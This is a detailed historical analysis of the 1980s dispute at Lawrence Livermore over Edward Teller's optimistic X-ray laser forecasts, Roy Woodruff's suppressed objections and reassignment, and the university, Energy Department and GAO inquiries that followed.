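GAO found dates for Excalibur in official documents, but no date for Super-Excalibur, which was to follow. Teller gave McFarlane dates for both, and this is the clearest case of his going further than the laboratory's management. The Los Angeles Times may have been referring partly to this when it reported in July 1988 that some of his predictions went well beyond his colleagues' assessments.

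GAO also asked scientists about Teller's date. Most of those who gave an opinion thought it conceivable, or not impossible, especially with considerable support. Teller had assumed only "moderate support", so their answers were less favourable to him than they sound. The scientists were also recalling, three or more years later, a judgement about 1984. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), GAO acknowledged that year that some of them might have changed their minds since the interviews.

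Woodruff's own warnings about Super-Excalibur were milder when he addressed people outside the laboratory. In a draft letter he circulated within Livermore in early February 1985, he wrote that the idea needed many experiments before anyone would know whether it was viable, and that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". He also called it "a very good idea" that the laboratory should develop as fast as possible. In the version that went to the Energy Department, dated 6 February, he wrote instead that Super-Excalibur was conceptually much simpler than Excalibur but that its physics might prove more difficult. A week later he included the new brightness goal in a presentation to a Senate working group on SDI, without giving a date for reaching it.

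Woodruff's sharpest warnings about Super-Excalibur are in two documents that stayed at Livermore, the February draft and the letter to Nitze, so an auditor who compared only what he and Teller sent to Washington would have underestimated how far apart they were. This does not show that Woodruff misled anyone, since he gave the senators no date and may have added warnings aloud. But the unsent warnings are a reason to treat similar wording in official documents as weak evidence that officials at the laboratory agreed with Teller.

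Woodruff also objected to Wood's claim about the number of beams, but GAO compared the wording and found that Miller, part of Woodruff's own management, had used much the same words to the Energy Department a few weeks earlier. Woodruff objected as well to Wood's use of artist's drawings of the laser in action, which he thought made something that existed only as a theoretical calculation look more reliable than it was. GAO mentions no comparison of the drawings, which could have impressed an official at least as much as the number did.

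In the boldest of the ten statements, Teller wrote to Nitze that a single module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles were all launched within its field of view. GAO did not look for official statements to compare with this claim, because it concerned a possible use of a concept that was still mainly theoretical. That decision is understandable, but it left the most consequential forecast out of the comparison.

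In his unsent letter, Woodruff wrote that the laboratory did "not have sufficient understanding nor data to be quantitative" about such results. He called it "not impossible, but very unlikely" that Livermore would ever develop a weapon close to the one Teller had described.

Batzel later made a similar admission about the evidence. On 19 February 1986, almost fourteen months after Teller wrote to Nitze, the House Armed Services Committee asked Batzel whether quantitative data supported the claim. He replied that there were "no data at this stage of the game which would support that". He later told GAO that Livermore had carried out tests relevant to certain aspects of Super-Excalibur, and that no data refuted Teller's idea either. The lack of contrary data means little for a concept at such an early stage. Batzel's testimony to the committee is stronger evidence on this point than Woodruff's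 letter, because Batzel had defended Teller's letters and had no obvious reason to play the claim down.

### The defence that the letters had qualifiers

Batzel argued that nothing in Teller's letters to Nitze and McFarlane violated the laws of physics, that Teller had described Super-Excalibur as possible "in principle", and that the letters contained many qualifiers, which they did. Teller wrote to McFarlane that, with moderate support and "considerable luck", the result "might" be accomplished "in principle". He used "could potentially" in the sentence about the desk-sized module. A careful reader would not have concluded that the weapon existed.

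"Could potentially" is compatible with almost any probability. Someone who gave the desk-sized weapon a one per cent chance could have written it, as could someone who gave it an even chance. Woodruff's "not impossible, but very unlikely" does not contradict it. The two men disagreed about how likely the weapon was, and such qualifiers gave Nitze and McFarlane no idea of that. "In principle" is also odd beside a date, because whatever physics allows in principle, it allows in any year. When Teller wrote that it might happen within a few years, he was forecasting what could be done in practice.

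Some of his wording was also more confident. He told Nitze that Super-Excalibur "seems likely" to make X-ray lasers "a really telling strategic defense technology". Here he did give a rough probability, which is hard to reconcile with Woodruff's.

### What the recipients took from it

Teller spoke to Nitze by telephone before Wood was due to deliver a classified letter, presumably the one dated 28 December. According to Nitze's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation*, Teller was worried that Nitze's upcoming trip with the Secretary of State might limit what Livermore could do. Teller spoke of developments that had "a real possibility in the near future". When Nitze asked what he meant by the near future, Teller said three years. He added that many of their friends were too conservative about the prospects.

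Nitze did not name the weapon in his note, so the three years could refer to Excalibur, to Super-Excalibur or to something less specific. He wrote down the number of years but nothing about funding or luck, which shows how a forecast could lose its conditions in conversation. He also wrote that he had "high confidence" in Wood, who was to bring the letter. Teller had warned Nitze that information about these developments was not readily available in Washington, which left him with few people to ask for a second opinion before the trip.

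Keyworth was harder to persuade, at least by the middle of 1985. On 11 June, a few hours before Teller was to see Reagan, Keyworth warned the White House chief of staff that Wood had made "rather startling claims" for the bomb-driven laser, whose feasibility was uncertain (Keyworth, 1985, *Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President*). He expected Teller to argue that a single device could destroy every Soviet missile, warhead and decoy, and to ask for $50 million to $80 million for underground experiments. This supports Batzel's view that Keyworth could make allowances for Teller's optimism. But Keyworth wrote the memo eighteen months after Teller's letter to him, and by then he had received Woodruff's memo and met him. He was also less cautious about two other Livermore lasers, which he described in the same memo as breakthroughs that could allow a demonstration of SDI's feasibility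 by 1988 or 1989.

Keyworth called the weapon "Excalibur", although the power he expected Teller to claim for it was closer to what Teller had told Nitze about Super-Excalibur. Keyworth was predicting a sales pitch and may have exaggerated it. But if the President's science adviser used one name for both concepts, other officials could easily have believed that a weapon with Super-Excalibur's far greater power would be ready by Excalibur's earlier date.

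Teller's meeting with Reagan that afternoon lasted about a quarter of an hour. The State Department historians who published Keyworth's memo report that nobody has found minutes of the meeting. Reagan wrote in his diary that Teller had reported on the state of research into stopping nuclear missiles, and that the bad news was Congress was cutting the funds. He did not record what Teller said about the X-ray laser.

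## Staff dissent at Livermore and how management answered it

Nitze and McFarlane could not have known from Teller's letters that Woodruff, who was in charge of the X-ray laser programme, disputed them. Outsiders know of the disagreement mainly from Woodruff's two unsent drafts, his 1987 grievance, and what he and his colleagues later told auditors and reporters. This insider testimony is good evidence that Woodruff disputed the letters and that their recipients were not shown his objections, but it is much weaker evidence about the laser. Woodruff drafted his first objection within six days of Teller's letter, so he did not invent the quarrel afterwards, but he could still have been wrong about the physics.

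### The letters that stayed at Livermore

Woodruff learned of Teller's letter to Keyworth from a leaked copy, not from his own director, according to Deborah Blum, a science writer at the Sacramento Bee, writing in *Physics and Society* (1989). Edward Reiss writes in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) that Woodruff went to Teller's office and demanded a retraction, which Teller refused. Woodruff then drafted his own letter, but Batzel said he would prefer that Woodruff not send it.

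Accounts differ on how firm Batzel was. GAO wrote that he "preferred" that neither of Woodruff's letters go out. Woodruff wrote in his grievance, which the Los Angeles Times quoted, that Batzel "refused to transmit correcting technical information or allow me to do so". In practice, a director's preference is not much different from an order when a subordinate wants to write to the White House. But two weeks later Woodruff did send Keyworth his memo on the state of the programme, and GAO mentions no objection to it. Batzel seems to have objected to letters that openly contradicted Teller.

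According to Woodruff's grievance, Batzel agreed to show him anything by Teller that he received, and to make Wood bring his activities fully into Woodruff's programme. Woodruff said that Batzel kept neither promise. Coffey reports that when Teller wrote to Nitze and McFarlane a year later, he sent copies to Batzel but not to Woodruff, who again had to rely on a leak to see them. If Batzel had promised to share Teller's writing, he broke that promise then, but the evidence that he made it is Woodruff's word.

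### Batzel's reasons

Batzel gave GAO different reasons for holding back the two letters. He said Keyworth would not misinterpret Teller's letter because he was a knowledgeable physicist who had already been briefed on the X-ray laser. Batzel added that Keyworth understood that Teller was a theoretical physicist and, like others, knew him to be a "technical optimist".

The argument is reasonable for Keyworth, who did warn the White House in June 1985 about Wood's "startling claims". But it works only if a reader who knows the writer is an optimist discounts his claims by roughly the right amount. Keyworth could not tell from Teller's reputation whether to expect the weapon two years late or twenty, and Woodruff's letter might have helped him judge.

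Batzel justified not sending Woodruff's draft to Nitze, who was not a physicist, partly by pointing to the qualifiers in Teller's letters. He also objected to a passage about funding, in which Woodruff had written that reaching Excalibur's brightness would take about $150 million more a year. Funding requests were supposed to go through the Energy Department, and Batzel did not want one of his managers asking an arms negotiator for money. He told the auditors that he had no problems with what Woodruff had written about the laser itself, and that he had wanted Woodruff to make his point to Nitze in person.

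In his comments on the laser, Woodruff judged that Livermore was "very unlikely" ever to build a weapon like the one Teller had described. Batzel may have meant only that Woodruff was entitled to his opinion. But if Batzel objected mainly to the draft's request for money, Woodruff could have deleted the request and sent the rest. GAO does not report that anyone suggested this.

Teller was less careful about the budget process. On 6 September 1985 Woodruff attended a programme review held by General James Abrahamson, the head of the SDI office, to present Livermore's work. Teller arrived partway through and said that Reagan had agreed to give the X-ray laser $100 million, according to R. Jeffrey Smith of *Science* and the writer Herbert Foerstel. Abrahamson took the money from other programmes. "Do you really want to challenge someone who says he's talked to the President?" one official asked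 Smith. GAO records no complaint from Batzel about Teller approaching officials over money. Batzel had less authority over Teller, who was formally retired, but Batzel's concern for the normal process seems to have restrained only Woodruff.

Batzel also held that only the director could speak for Livermore. The science writer T. A. Heppenheimer reported in 1989 that when Woodruff complained, Batzel replied that Teller met the President as a private citizen. Under this rule, Teller could write what he liked because he was not a laboratory official, although he used its letterhead. Woodruff was writing as the associate director responsible for the laser, so his letter would have committed the laboratory and needed Batzel's approval. He was therefore less free to write about the programme than Teller, who had no responsibility for it. Livermore's executive officer told GAO that the laboratory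 generally followed the university's tradition of free expression, both internally and externally. The laboratory planned a formal written policy only after the dispute, to separate management's views from those of individual scientists.

### Corrections by word of mouth

Woodruff did get to correct Teller's claims in meetings with Keyworth and Nitze. He met Keyworth briefly on 15 February 1984 and told GAO that he had used the meeting to clarify Teller's letter. He spent about two hours with Nitze on 7 February 1985 and, by his account, went through the letter in considerable detail and had ample opportunity to state his views.

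For Nitze, the briefing may have been at least as good as the letter. He heard the correction a week after Woodruff had drafted it, so Batzel's decision caused little delay. Nitze could also ask questions, which may have been more useful than another technical letter to someone without training in physics.

But Woodruff left Nitze nothing in writing. Nitze could reread Teller's letter or show it to colleagues, but he had only his memory or his own notes of what Woodruff had told him. GAO's report gives only Woodruff's account of the briefing.

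The gaps in the written record mattered more when GAO investigated. GAO relied on documents as far as it could and did not try to establish what either side had said aloud, so it would not have taken into account any warning Woodruff gave in conversation. His unsent drafts survived at Livermore. Without them, the auditors would have had little more than his memory as evidence of what he had objected to at the time.

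George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, looked into the charges for the Energy Department in 1987. He concluded that Batzel had acted within his authority as director when he asked Woodruff not to put his opposing views in writing. But Dacey also said that, in retrospect, the record would have been more complete if those views had been documented more fully. Even if Batzel's request was proper, it made the dispute harder for others to judge.

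Other recipients did not hear the correction. Woodruff never drafted a letter to McFarlane, because he assumed Batzel would object, as he had to the one for Nitze. On 20 February 1985 Woodruff met two members of McFarlane's National Security Council staff, but he told GAO they did not discuss the X-ray laser. This is puzzling, since he had criticised Teller's letter to Nitze at length less than two weeks earlier. He may have had a reason that GAO did not report, but Batzel does not seem to have prevented him from raising the subject. After Wood briefed Casey in April, Woodruff tried to arrange a meeting with Casey and failed, although he reached most of the officials who had received copies.

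### Resignation and reassignment

In 1985 Woodruff began checking the laboratory's records of classified briefings. He found that Wood had been briefing senior officials at the SDI office about the laser, Blum wrote in *Physics and Society*. Woodruff asked to leave his post on 29 October, the date in his own grievance, though some later accounts give 19 October.

Woodruff explained in the grievance that by staying in his post he was lending his "technical credibility" to what Teller and Wood told officials. Officials who knew he ran the programme could take his silence as agreement, so he helped make Teller's claims believable even if he never repeated them. This complaint was separate from his being unable to send a letter. He described himself as "constructively demoted", meaning that Batzel's inaction had left him no real choice but to step down.

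Outsiders learned little from the resignation. Smith reported that Woodruff referred journalists to a statement from the laboratory and that Teller would not discuss the matter. An official in Washington could see that the head of weapons design had stepped down, but not that he had done so over the accuracy of reports on the laser, which became public two years later as the reason for his resignation.

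Woodruff moved to Z Division, a small and highly secret unit that analysed intelligence on foreign weapons. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had suggested the move himself, as a temporary way to clear his office for his successor. According to his grievance, Batzel then "unilaterally downgraded" him to analyst, an entry-level position, and barred him from assignments that would make him visible. He also accused Batzel of making false and defamatory statements about why he had asked to move.

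According to Blum's 1988 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, colleagues began offering Woodruff their sympathy, and when he asked why, they told him Batzel had said that he resigned because of stress and a midlife crisis. Reiss writes that Woodruff called his new windowless office "Gorky West", after the city where the Soviet government sent dissidents. Hardman (2016), in *UC Berkeley*, draws on Blum's article and later press reports to describe a menial job in a "windowless cubbyhole".

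Most of this evidence comes from Woodruff or from writers who sympathised with him. Batzel refused to speak to Blum, and GAO had agreed not to examine the grievance. Woodruff had proposed the move to Z Division, so the move alone was not a punishment. But if the grievance describes the change accurately, it is hard to see an innocent reason for placing the former head of weapons design in an entry-level job. William Broad's 1992 book *Teller's War* tells the wider story of Teller's campaign for the laser.

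### The complaint to the university

Woodruff took his case to the university, which was formally his employer. According to Blum's 1988 article, Woodruff approached Harold Weaver, who led a university committee that oversaw the laboratory. The committee had already sent someone to talk to Batzel about the matter, but nobody had talked to Woodruff. "We were bamboozled by the laboratory," Weaver later said.

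Woodruff also met William Frazer, a senior vice president of the university, before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree largely because of SDI. He warned Frazer that the White House was getting biased information about SDI. Blum wrote in *Physics and Society* that Frazer acknowledged doing nothing to pass on the warning. Nobody can say whether passing it on would have changed the American position at Reykjavik, and Livermore had by then given the SDI office its corrected test data. Frazer could still have asked whether the warning was justified.

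On 3 April 1987 Woodruff filed his grievance with David Gardner, the university's president. Dennis Marino, the acting coordinator for employee relations, wrote a memo about how to respond. He suggested telling Woodruff to "perfect" the complaint, which would weigh it down with procedure. In that form, Marino thought, it "wouldn't sell" on the television news programme *60 Minutes*. He also suggested that Gardner call for a review, because this "would sell well".

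The memo is evidence of how one official thought, but the Los Angeles Times, which reported it, did not say that anyone followed his advice about the complaint. Gardner did order an inquiry, possibly for better reasons than publicity, and gave it to James Kane, his special assistant for the laboratories and a former laboratory employee. But Marino was not alone in seeing the affair as a matter of public relations. A university press officer told Blum that the university's only mistake had been to let a public relations fiasco develop.

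One difficulty was that Woodruff had to turn a disagreement about physics into a complaint about his job. The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Special Committee of the Academic Senate* (1989) describes Livermore's formal procedure for appealing a dismissal or layoff, in which an independent hearing officer could make a binding decision. The officer could restore someone's job but had no obvious way to decide whether a letter to the White House was accurate. José Fulco, the Santa Barbara physicist, reported that the president of a society of scientists and engineers had asked for a formal way to resolve technical disputes, perhaps with peer review.

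The personnel complaint had some success. Blum reported that Woodruff eventually regained a position of authority under Gardner's guidance, although Gardner never met him. But the university rejected Woodruff's requests for an investigation into whether Livermore was describing its SDI work honestly, and Blum did not count Kane's inquiry as a formal investigation. Paul Brown, the head of Livermore's arms control office, generally defended the university's management but thought it should have investigated the reasons for Woodruff's resignation when it happened.

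Brown also wrote that Woodruff "was right to be concerned" about how the assessments reached officials and influenced policy, but he chose not to address who was right about the technology. His support carries some weight because he was a manager at the laboratory and disagreed with other critics there.

### Other critics

George Maenchen had raised the calibration problem in a memo, as a technical matter within the programme. In the letter to George Miller that Hey describes, Paul Robinson of Los Alamos also wrote that Livermore's managers were losing credibility because they had failed to stand up to Teller and Wood. Woodruff was one of those managers. If Robinson meant to include him, then Robinson, a senior scientist with the right clearances, either did not know that Woodruff had tried to correct Teller or was not impressed by the attempt. Robinson worked for a rival laboratory, but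 his letter shows that Woodruff was not the only senior weapons scientist who thought Livermore had a problem with Teller.

Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder were Livermore physicists who criticised the laboratory openly. Kidder had led its laser fusion programme when it began in the 1960s. According to Foerstel, they wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Edward Markey, complaining that Livermore's objections to a nuclear test ban rested solely on the X-ray laser programme. Their complaint was partly about arms control policy, but Woodruff wanted to continue the programme, which would require more tests. His agreement with them is therefore more persuasive than if all three had wanted the same policy.

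Livermore handled one of Kidder's disagreements differently from Woodruff's. In 1987 six members of Congress asked the director to let Kidder study whether the country's existing nuclear weapons would remain reliable without further testing. The director agreed and gave him the time and information he needed. The weapons programme wrote its own study and reached different conclusions. Brown, who co-wrote that study, cited the episode in *Physics and Society* as proof of the freedom staff had.

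Congress could read both studies instead of relying on someone's memory of what Kidder had said in a meeting. But Kidder's opportunity came after members of Congress asked for him by name, which they could do because he was already known as a critic. Nitze could hardly have asked to see Woodruff's draft, because he did not know it existed.

Fulco counted only a handful of strong dissenters among more than 2,000 scientific and technical staff. He was surprised that so few staff criticised SDI publicly when so many outside scientists opposed it. The staff's silence does not show that they agreed with Teller. People who disliked weapons work would often have chosen other jobs, and those who stayed could not discuss secret results in public. Some may also have been deterred by what happened to Woodruff.

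The Academic Senate's committee found that laboratory employees were at least as free to express their views as people at similar organisations. It was more worried that the laboratories as institutions would present a single point of view. Frazer told the committee that the laboratories were "inherently not going to give a balanced view of the widest range of information". Brown had evidence to the contrary. Livermore's analysts had found that an early defence using rockets in space would need ten times as many rockets against a modernised Soviet force, and Miller reported this work to Congress in 1987. Livermore could evidently deliver unwelcome findings about SDI when its management agreed with them. Woodruff's difficulty was that his director would not present a disagreement between two of the laboratory's own scientists to officials.

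### The leak and the Energy Secretary's warning

The grievance became public in October 1987. The Southern California Federation of Scientists, a group whose members mostly opposed SDI, gave copies of it and of Marino's memo to the Los Angeles Times. Some later accounts wrongly name a different organisation. The federation's co-chair, Robert Nelson of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told the newspaper that the copies had come in the mail and that he had no idea who had sent them. Woodruff confirmed that they were genuine but called their release "totally inappropriate".

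Nelson also said that "technically incorrect" was "just a buzzword for fraud". Woodruff had made no such accusation in the passages the newspaper quoted. His complaint about exaggeration by two colleagues was now being used against the whole missile defence programme, and the programme's defenders could dismiss it as politics. According to Coffey, Teller responded that Woodruff had not been "a constructive member of the team" and said that secrecy prevented him from telling the real story. Woodruff had also told reporters that secrecy kept him from naming the false statements, so readers had to judge the two men mostly by reputation.

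On a visit to Livermore in July 1988, a week after GAO's report became public, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists against airing their disagreements in public. He said he favoured freedom of expression within the laboratory, but not scientists "going public on opposite sides of the issue" if this would damage the lab. "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times. He thought that opponents of SDI were using Woodruff. He said "I put my money on Dr. Teller" and praised Teller's restraint in not responding.

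Herrington had a reasonable point about exploitation, as Nelson's remark about fraud shows. But Woodruff had tried to settle the matter inside the laboratory, and then through the university, before someone else released his complaint. Herrington was also taking a side in public while asking scientists not to. Another official in his department had shown the same attitude. The University of California Academic Senate quotes S. R. Foley, an assistant secretary, as saying in 1987 that it was "inappropriate" for a Livermore staff member to review Batzel's testimony.

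Woodruff replied that he and other laboratory scientists had a responsibility to give technical assessments in their fields, no matter who used them. "I have no desire to damage the lab," he said. "But I do place my country and my principles above the lab." Brown describes him giving a similar answer some years earlier. After a newspaper interview in which Woodruff discussed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, the then Energy Secretary phoned him at 5:30 in the morning and asked how he dared oppose the administration's policy. Woodruff said he worked for the university, not the administration, and by his account the secretary apologised.

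The Academic Senate's committee criticised the university for its slow response to Herrington's warning. The Los Angeles Times editorial *A Gag on Science* (1988) defended Woodruff within days of the warning. It called Herrington's remarks an attempt to silence a dissident and argued that the public needed Woodruff's professional conclusions in a political debate about the weapon. It also called the attempt illegal, but did not name a law that Herrington had broken.

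By then Woodruff ran Livermore's work on verifying Soviet compliance with arms treaties. He told the newspaper that he hoped to stay, but had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him and had put his house up for sale in case his position became "untenable". He later moved to Los Alamos. Hardman describes the move as if it followed directly from Woodruff's 1985 resignation, but the Los Angeles Times article Hardman cites about the departure appeared in 1990.

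## What the official inquiries asked and found

When his complaint became public in October 1987, Woodruff told the Los Angeles Times that there had "never been a full investigation by anyone". Three people had already looked into his charges, one for the university and two for the Energy Department, and GAO began a fourth inquiry the next month. Official reviewers could question both sides, and GAO's auditors could also read the secret letters, which reporters could not. But reviewers answer the question their sponsor sets, and none of the four inquiries led to a published ruling on whether Teller and Wood had told officials the truth.

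| Inquiry | Commissioned by | Ties to the laboratories | Access | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Kane, 1987 | The university's president, David Gardner | Former laboratory employee; the university's liaison to Livermore and Los Alamos | Not public | Woodruff's charges against Teller and Wood | "A valid difference of opinion" |
| George Dacey, April 1987 | Energy Department | Former president of Sandia | Not public | Woodruff's allegations | Teller and Wood were optimistic and spoke as individuals; Batzel acted within his authority |
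| John Foster, May 1987 | Energy Department | Helped set up Livermore; its director from 1961 to 1965 | Not public, but he reported the views of five officials | Woodruff's allegations | Teller and Wood were optimistic and spoke as individuals; the officials did not feel misled |
| GAO, November 1987 to June 1988 | Representative George Brown | None known when it began | Livermore's files from 1981 to 1987; interviews with its scientists | Did Teller and Wood tell officials much the same as the official channel? | Mostly yes; the scientists disagreed about accuracy |

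### The university and the Energy Department

The public has only a few sentences of Kane's finding, which a university spokesman relayed to the newspaper. Kane said that Teller and Wood were "optimistic about the laser's feasibility" and that Woodruff was more conservative. He may have had good grounds for this, but the spokesman did not say what Kane had read or whom he had asked.

It is unclear whether Kane heard Woodruff's side. In the American Physical Society's newsletter, Deborah Blum quotes Representative Brown's complaint that the university's liaison to Livermore, which was Kane's job, had failed to meet Woodruff to discuss his evidence despite repeated requests. But Brown accused the senior vice president, William Frazer, of the same failure, and Blum reports in the same article that Frazer did meet Woodruff in 1986. Brown may have meant a meeting devoted to the evidence, or his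 charge may have been too broad.

The university had a stake in the answer, more for its reputation than for money. Kane wrote in the newsletter that the university received about $7 million a year for managing the two laboratories, out of a total budget of more than $6 billion. The university justified its role by the quality and independence of the laboratories' technical work, so a finding that Livermore had misinformed the White House would also have counted against the university.

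The Energy Department chose two physicists who had each run a weapons laboratory. Dacey was president of Sandia from 1981 to 1986. Its staff helped write the May 1984 plan that put Excalibur in the foreseeable future, so his laboratory had contributed to one of the disputed forecasts. Foster had directed Livermore soon after Teller held the same post. Although the department would have had trouble finding anyone with the right clearances and expertise who had no such history, a sceptic would not have picked these two.

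Woodruff called the department's inquiry "a quick, perfunctory look-see". Dacey's report came in the same month as Woodruff's grievance, and Foster's came a month later. That timing fits Woodruff's description, unless the department had started work before he filed the grievance.

The university's spokesman said that the department had "found no validity to Woodruff's allegations". GAO's published summary of the two reports is less dismissive. Dacey and Foster agreed that Teller and Wood had been optimistic, though Woodruff had charged that they were "overly" optimistic. Dacey defended Batzel's right to keep Woodruff's objections off paper, so he accepted that Batzel had done so. He also noted that Woodruff had access to officials, at least in conversation. Woodruff did have that access to Keyworth and Nitze, but he later told GAO that he had no opportunity to present his views to McFarlane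 or Casey.

Both reviewers concluded that Teller and Wood had presented their views as those of individual scientists. Teller's wording makes this doubtful. "We expect to be able to realize this advance," he wrote to Nitze about Excalibur, and Nitze had little reason to think that "we" meant only Teller, who was retired. Keyworth also saw Teller as reporting on the laboratory's work. In *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President* (1985), the memo that warned the White House about Wood's "startling claims", Keyworth wrote that Teller would probably discuss the accomplishments of "his parent laboratory".

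### Whether the recipients felt misled

Foster reported that five officials did not feel misled by the presentations they had received, which they saw as no different from those of other experts who promoted "visionary" technologies. The five were General Abrahamson of the SDI office, Keyworth, McFarlane, Nitze, and John Poindexter, McFarlane's deputy and then successor. Their views are better evidence than Batzel's opinion of how Keyworth would read a letter, because they come from the recipients themselves.

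It still has a weakness, because people given a false impression do not feel misled until they find out it is false, and senior officials who have found out may not want to admit it to a government reviewer. The comparison with other visionaries also sets a low standard, since other promoters of missile defence may have exaggerated just as much.

Casey is not on Foster's list, although Wood had given Casey the uncorrected test figures and Woodruff had never managed to see him. Casey had been gravely ill since December 1986 and died in May 1987, so Foster probably could not ask him.

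Keyworth's memo of 11 June 1985 is the best support for Foster's finding because it was written at the time. He called the developments in the X-ray laser "tentative" before Livermore gave the SDI office its revised test data, so his scepticism did not depend on the correction. But he also had reasons to play down the laser that were unrelated to whether it would work. He thought a working one would be a powerful first-strike weapon and therefore destabilising, and he wrote that the administration had deliberately kept the programme "out of SDI's limelight".

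Keyworth sent a copy of the memo to McFarlane, who sat in on Teller's meeting with Reagan that afternoon. McFarlane had received Teller's date for Super-Excalibur the previous December and had not heard from Woodruff. By June at the latest, he had a written warning from the President's science adviser. The published documents show no similar warning reaching him in the preceding five and a half months.

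Officials could discount Teller's claims and still support funding his work. Keyworth wrote that the money he expected Teller to request "could, and should" be available within the Energy Department. He wanted the government to keep describing the work as a "hedge" against Soviet breakthroughs. A growing budget is therefore weak evidence that officials believed what Teller told them.

The reported decision of September 1985 is harder to explain in this way. Abrahamson is said to have moved $100 million to the X-ray laser after Teller told him that Reagan had agreed to it. If so, it is the clearest known case of Teller's word changing a decision. But the story rests on R. Jeffrey Smith's reporting in *Science*, which relied at least partly on an unnamed official. Reagan's diary entry on the June meeting mentions cuts by Congress but no promise of money. GAO's 1986 report lists a proposed increase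 of $62 million that year for X-ray laser work at three laboratories. This may reflect the same decision, but the amounts differ and the connection is only a guess.

Even if Smith was right, the transfer would not show that Abrahamson misunderstood the laser, because he would have acted on what Teller said about the President, not about the physics. He could have moved the money and still truthfully told Foster that he did not feel misled about the technology.

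### GAO's comparison

In his request of 26 October 1987, Representative Brown raised concerns about how Livermore had presented the programme's results to Congress, administration officials and the public. His office then agreed with GAO on a narrower inquiry. The auditors would compare what was reported through the official channel with what Teller and Wood had said. They would not systematically examine statements to the public, and would leave out Woodruff's grievance, including whether Batzel had punished him.

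GAO used the official channel's statements, "without additional verification", as its standard of comparison. It did not determine whether either channel was correct. This was reasonable for auditors, who could check whether two documents gave similar dates but could not independently predict a laser's brightness. Officials in Washington also had few other sources of advice. Paul Brown of Livermore wrote in the American Physical Society's newsletter that when policymakers wanted advice on the technical aspects of nuclear weapons, "they ask us".

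But the choice meant that GAO compared two accounts from the same laboratory without checking either against the facts. If Teller and Livermore's managers had both forecast a weapon by the same year and both been wrong, GAO would have recorded a match. Something like this happened with Excalibur. Teller's date was compatible with the official plans, and nobody ever built the weapon. Nor would a mismatch have proved Teller wrong, because the managers might have been too cautious. The comparison could show whether Teller and Wood had departed from their laboratory's line, which was part of Woodruff's complaint, but not whether the government had heard the truth.

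The design was also poorly suited to finding omissions, such as the extra funding on which Teller's date for Excalibur depended.

GAO wrote that it had compared what "these same officials" were told through each channel, but in most of the cases it cites, the officials were different. Keyworth did receive Woodruff's memo of January 1984, but the other official statements went to a White House advisory panel, the Energy Department and a group of senators. GAO's report does not show that any of them reached Nitze, McFarlane or Casey. The comparison shows whether Teller's statements differed from his colleagues', but it is much weaker evidence of what an official who had read only Teller's letter would have believed.

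GAO concluded that "most" of the statements Woodruff disputed were similar to statements made through the official channel. This is accurate as a count, since seven of his ten examples have some counterpart in GAO's report. But the agreement is weak, because only two of the seven are forecasts that were made first through the official channel.

### What the scientists told the auditors

GAO also asked Livermore scientists who knew the programme whether the disputed statements were accurate, and found "no general agreement" among them. It contacted the main people in the dispute, the current and former leaders of the X-ray laser programme, and others with important information, including people whom Woodruff and Wood had named as able to support their views. GAO did not report how many scientists it asked. Most of those with an opinion thought Teller's date for Super-Excalibur was at least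 conceivable. Most also considered Wood's efficiency figure technically correct, and his energy figure too if judged by the uncorrected data. On Teller's letter to Keyworth, GAO reported only that opinions differed.

If each side nominates supporters to be interviewed, auditors will almost certainly find disagreement. The interviews are good evidence that informed people at Livermore defended both positions. They do not reliably show which position was more common there, even where GAO reports a majority, and they cannot establish which was right.

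GAO had consulted other laboratories and outside reviewers in 1986, but for the 1988 report it worked only at Livermore and the Energy Department's headquarters. The report mentions no interviews with physicists from outside Livermore or with the officials who had received the disputed statements, and it cites only Foster on how those officials reacted. Livermore's scientists picked out documents for the auditors to read, though the auditors also searched the files themselves.

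Before publishing its report, GAO discussed its results with Woodruff, Batzel, Teller, Wood and others, and reported that they all "generally concurred" with the information. Woodruff and Teller are very unlikely to have both agreed with the report if it had decided between them.

Hardman describes a less even-handed process. His account draws on the papers of Keith Miller, a Berkeley mathematician in a group of faculty critics of the laboratory. The group used a state law on access to information to obtain documents about the inquiry. According to these documents, a draft of GAO's report went to senior Livermore officials for comment, and Wood supplied the most extensive comments, but Woodruff never received a copy. Both accounts could be true, since GAO could have discussed its results with Woodruff without giving him the text. But Wood, whose statements were under review, had a chance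 to influence the report's wording, and Woodruff did not.

### How people read GAO's report

GAO released the report on 15 July 1988. The Los Angeles Times reported that much of what Teller had said matched the early optimism of other scientists on the project, but that some of his predictions went well beyond theirs. This summary is fair, because GAO found official dates for Excalibur but none for Super-Excalibur.

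Other accounts of the GAO report are less accurate. In 1989 The Scientist described GAO as standing by its conclusion that Teller's letters "were not unwarranted at the time". The 1988 report contains no such conclusion, because GAO had expressly declined to judge whether the statements were correct. Either GAO was claiming more than it had investigated, or the newspaper overstated GAO's position. By contrast, GAO's catalogue lists the report under "Fraud" and "Whistleblowers", although the auditors made no finding of fraud and did not examine how the laboratory had treated Woodruff.

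Some later accounts credit GAO with saying that Teller and Wood were "essentially off the scale on the optimistic side", but the phrase is not in GAO's published report. Those accounts cite Blum's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which IRE, an association of investigative journalists, dates to July/August 1988. Blum may have been quoting someone who worked on the inquiry or heard the secret briefing that GAO gave Representative Brown in February.

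### The challenge of 1989

According to Hardman, five of the eight scientists GAO had interviewed said in January 1989 that the auditors had misrepresented them. GAO never withdrew the report, so Hardman's statement that it "collapsed" is too strong, but the complaint is serious if his numbers are right.

The public report attributes few opinions to named scientists, so most of the five were probably objecting to GAO's summary of what they had said as a group. GAO's statement that the scientists disagreed about the letter to Keyworth would be literally true whether they had split evenly, five to three for Woodruff, or five to three for Teller, and a member of Congress could not have told which. Hardman does not say which side the five had taken or which of GAO's summaries they objected to, so even now the complaint does not show the balance of opinion.

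Representative Pete Stark, a California Democrat, asked GAO to retract the report, which he called "inaccurate, misleading, and biased". GAO refused in a three-page letter. The Scientist quotes GAO as saying that its auditors had checked and had "accurately reported what we were told at the time". GAO suggested that some of the scientists might have changed their minds, which is possible because the dispute had been in the press for more than a year. It is also possible that some felt freer to criticise Teller after Batzel retired. The interview notes would help settle this, but they are not public.

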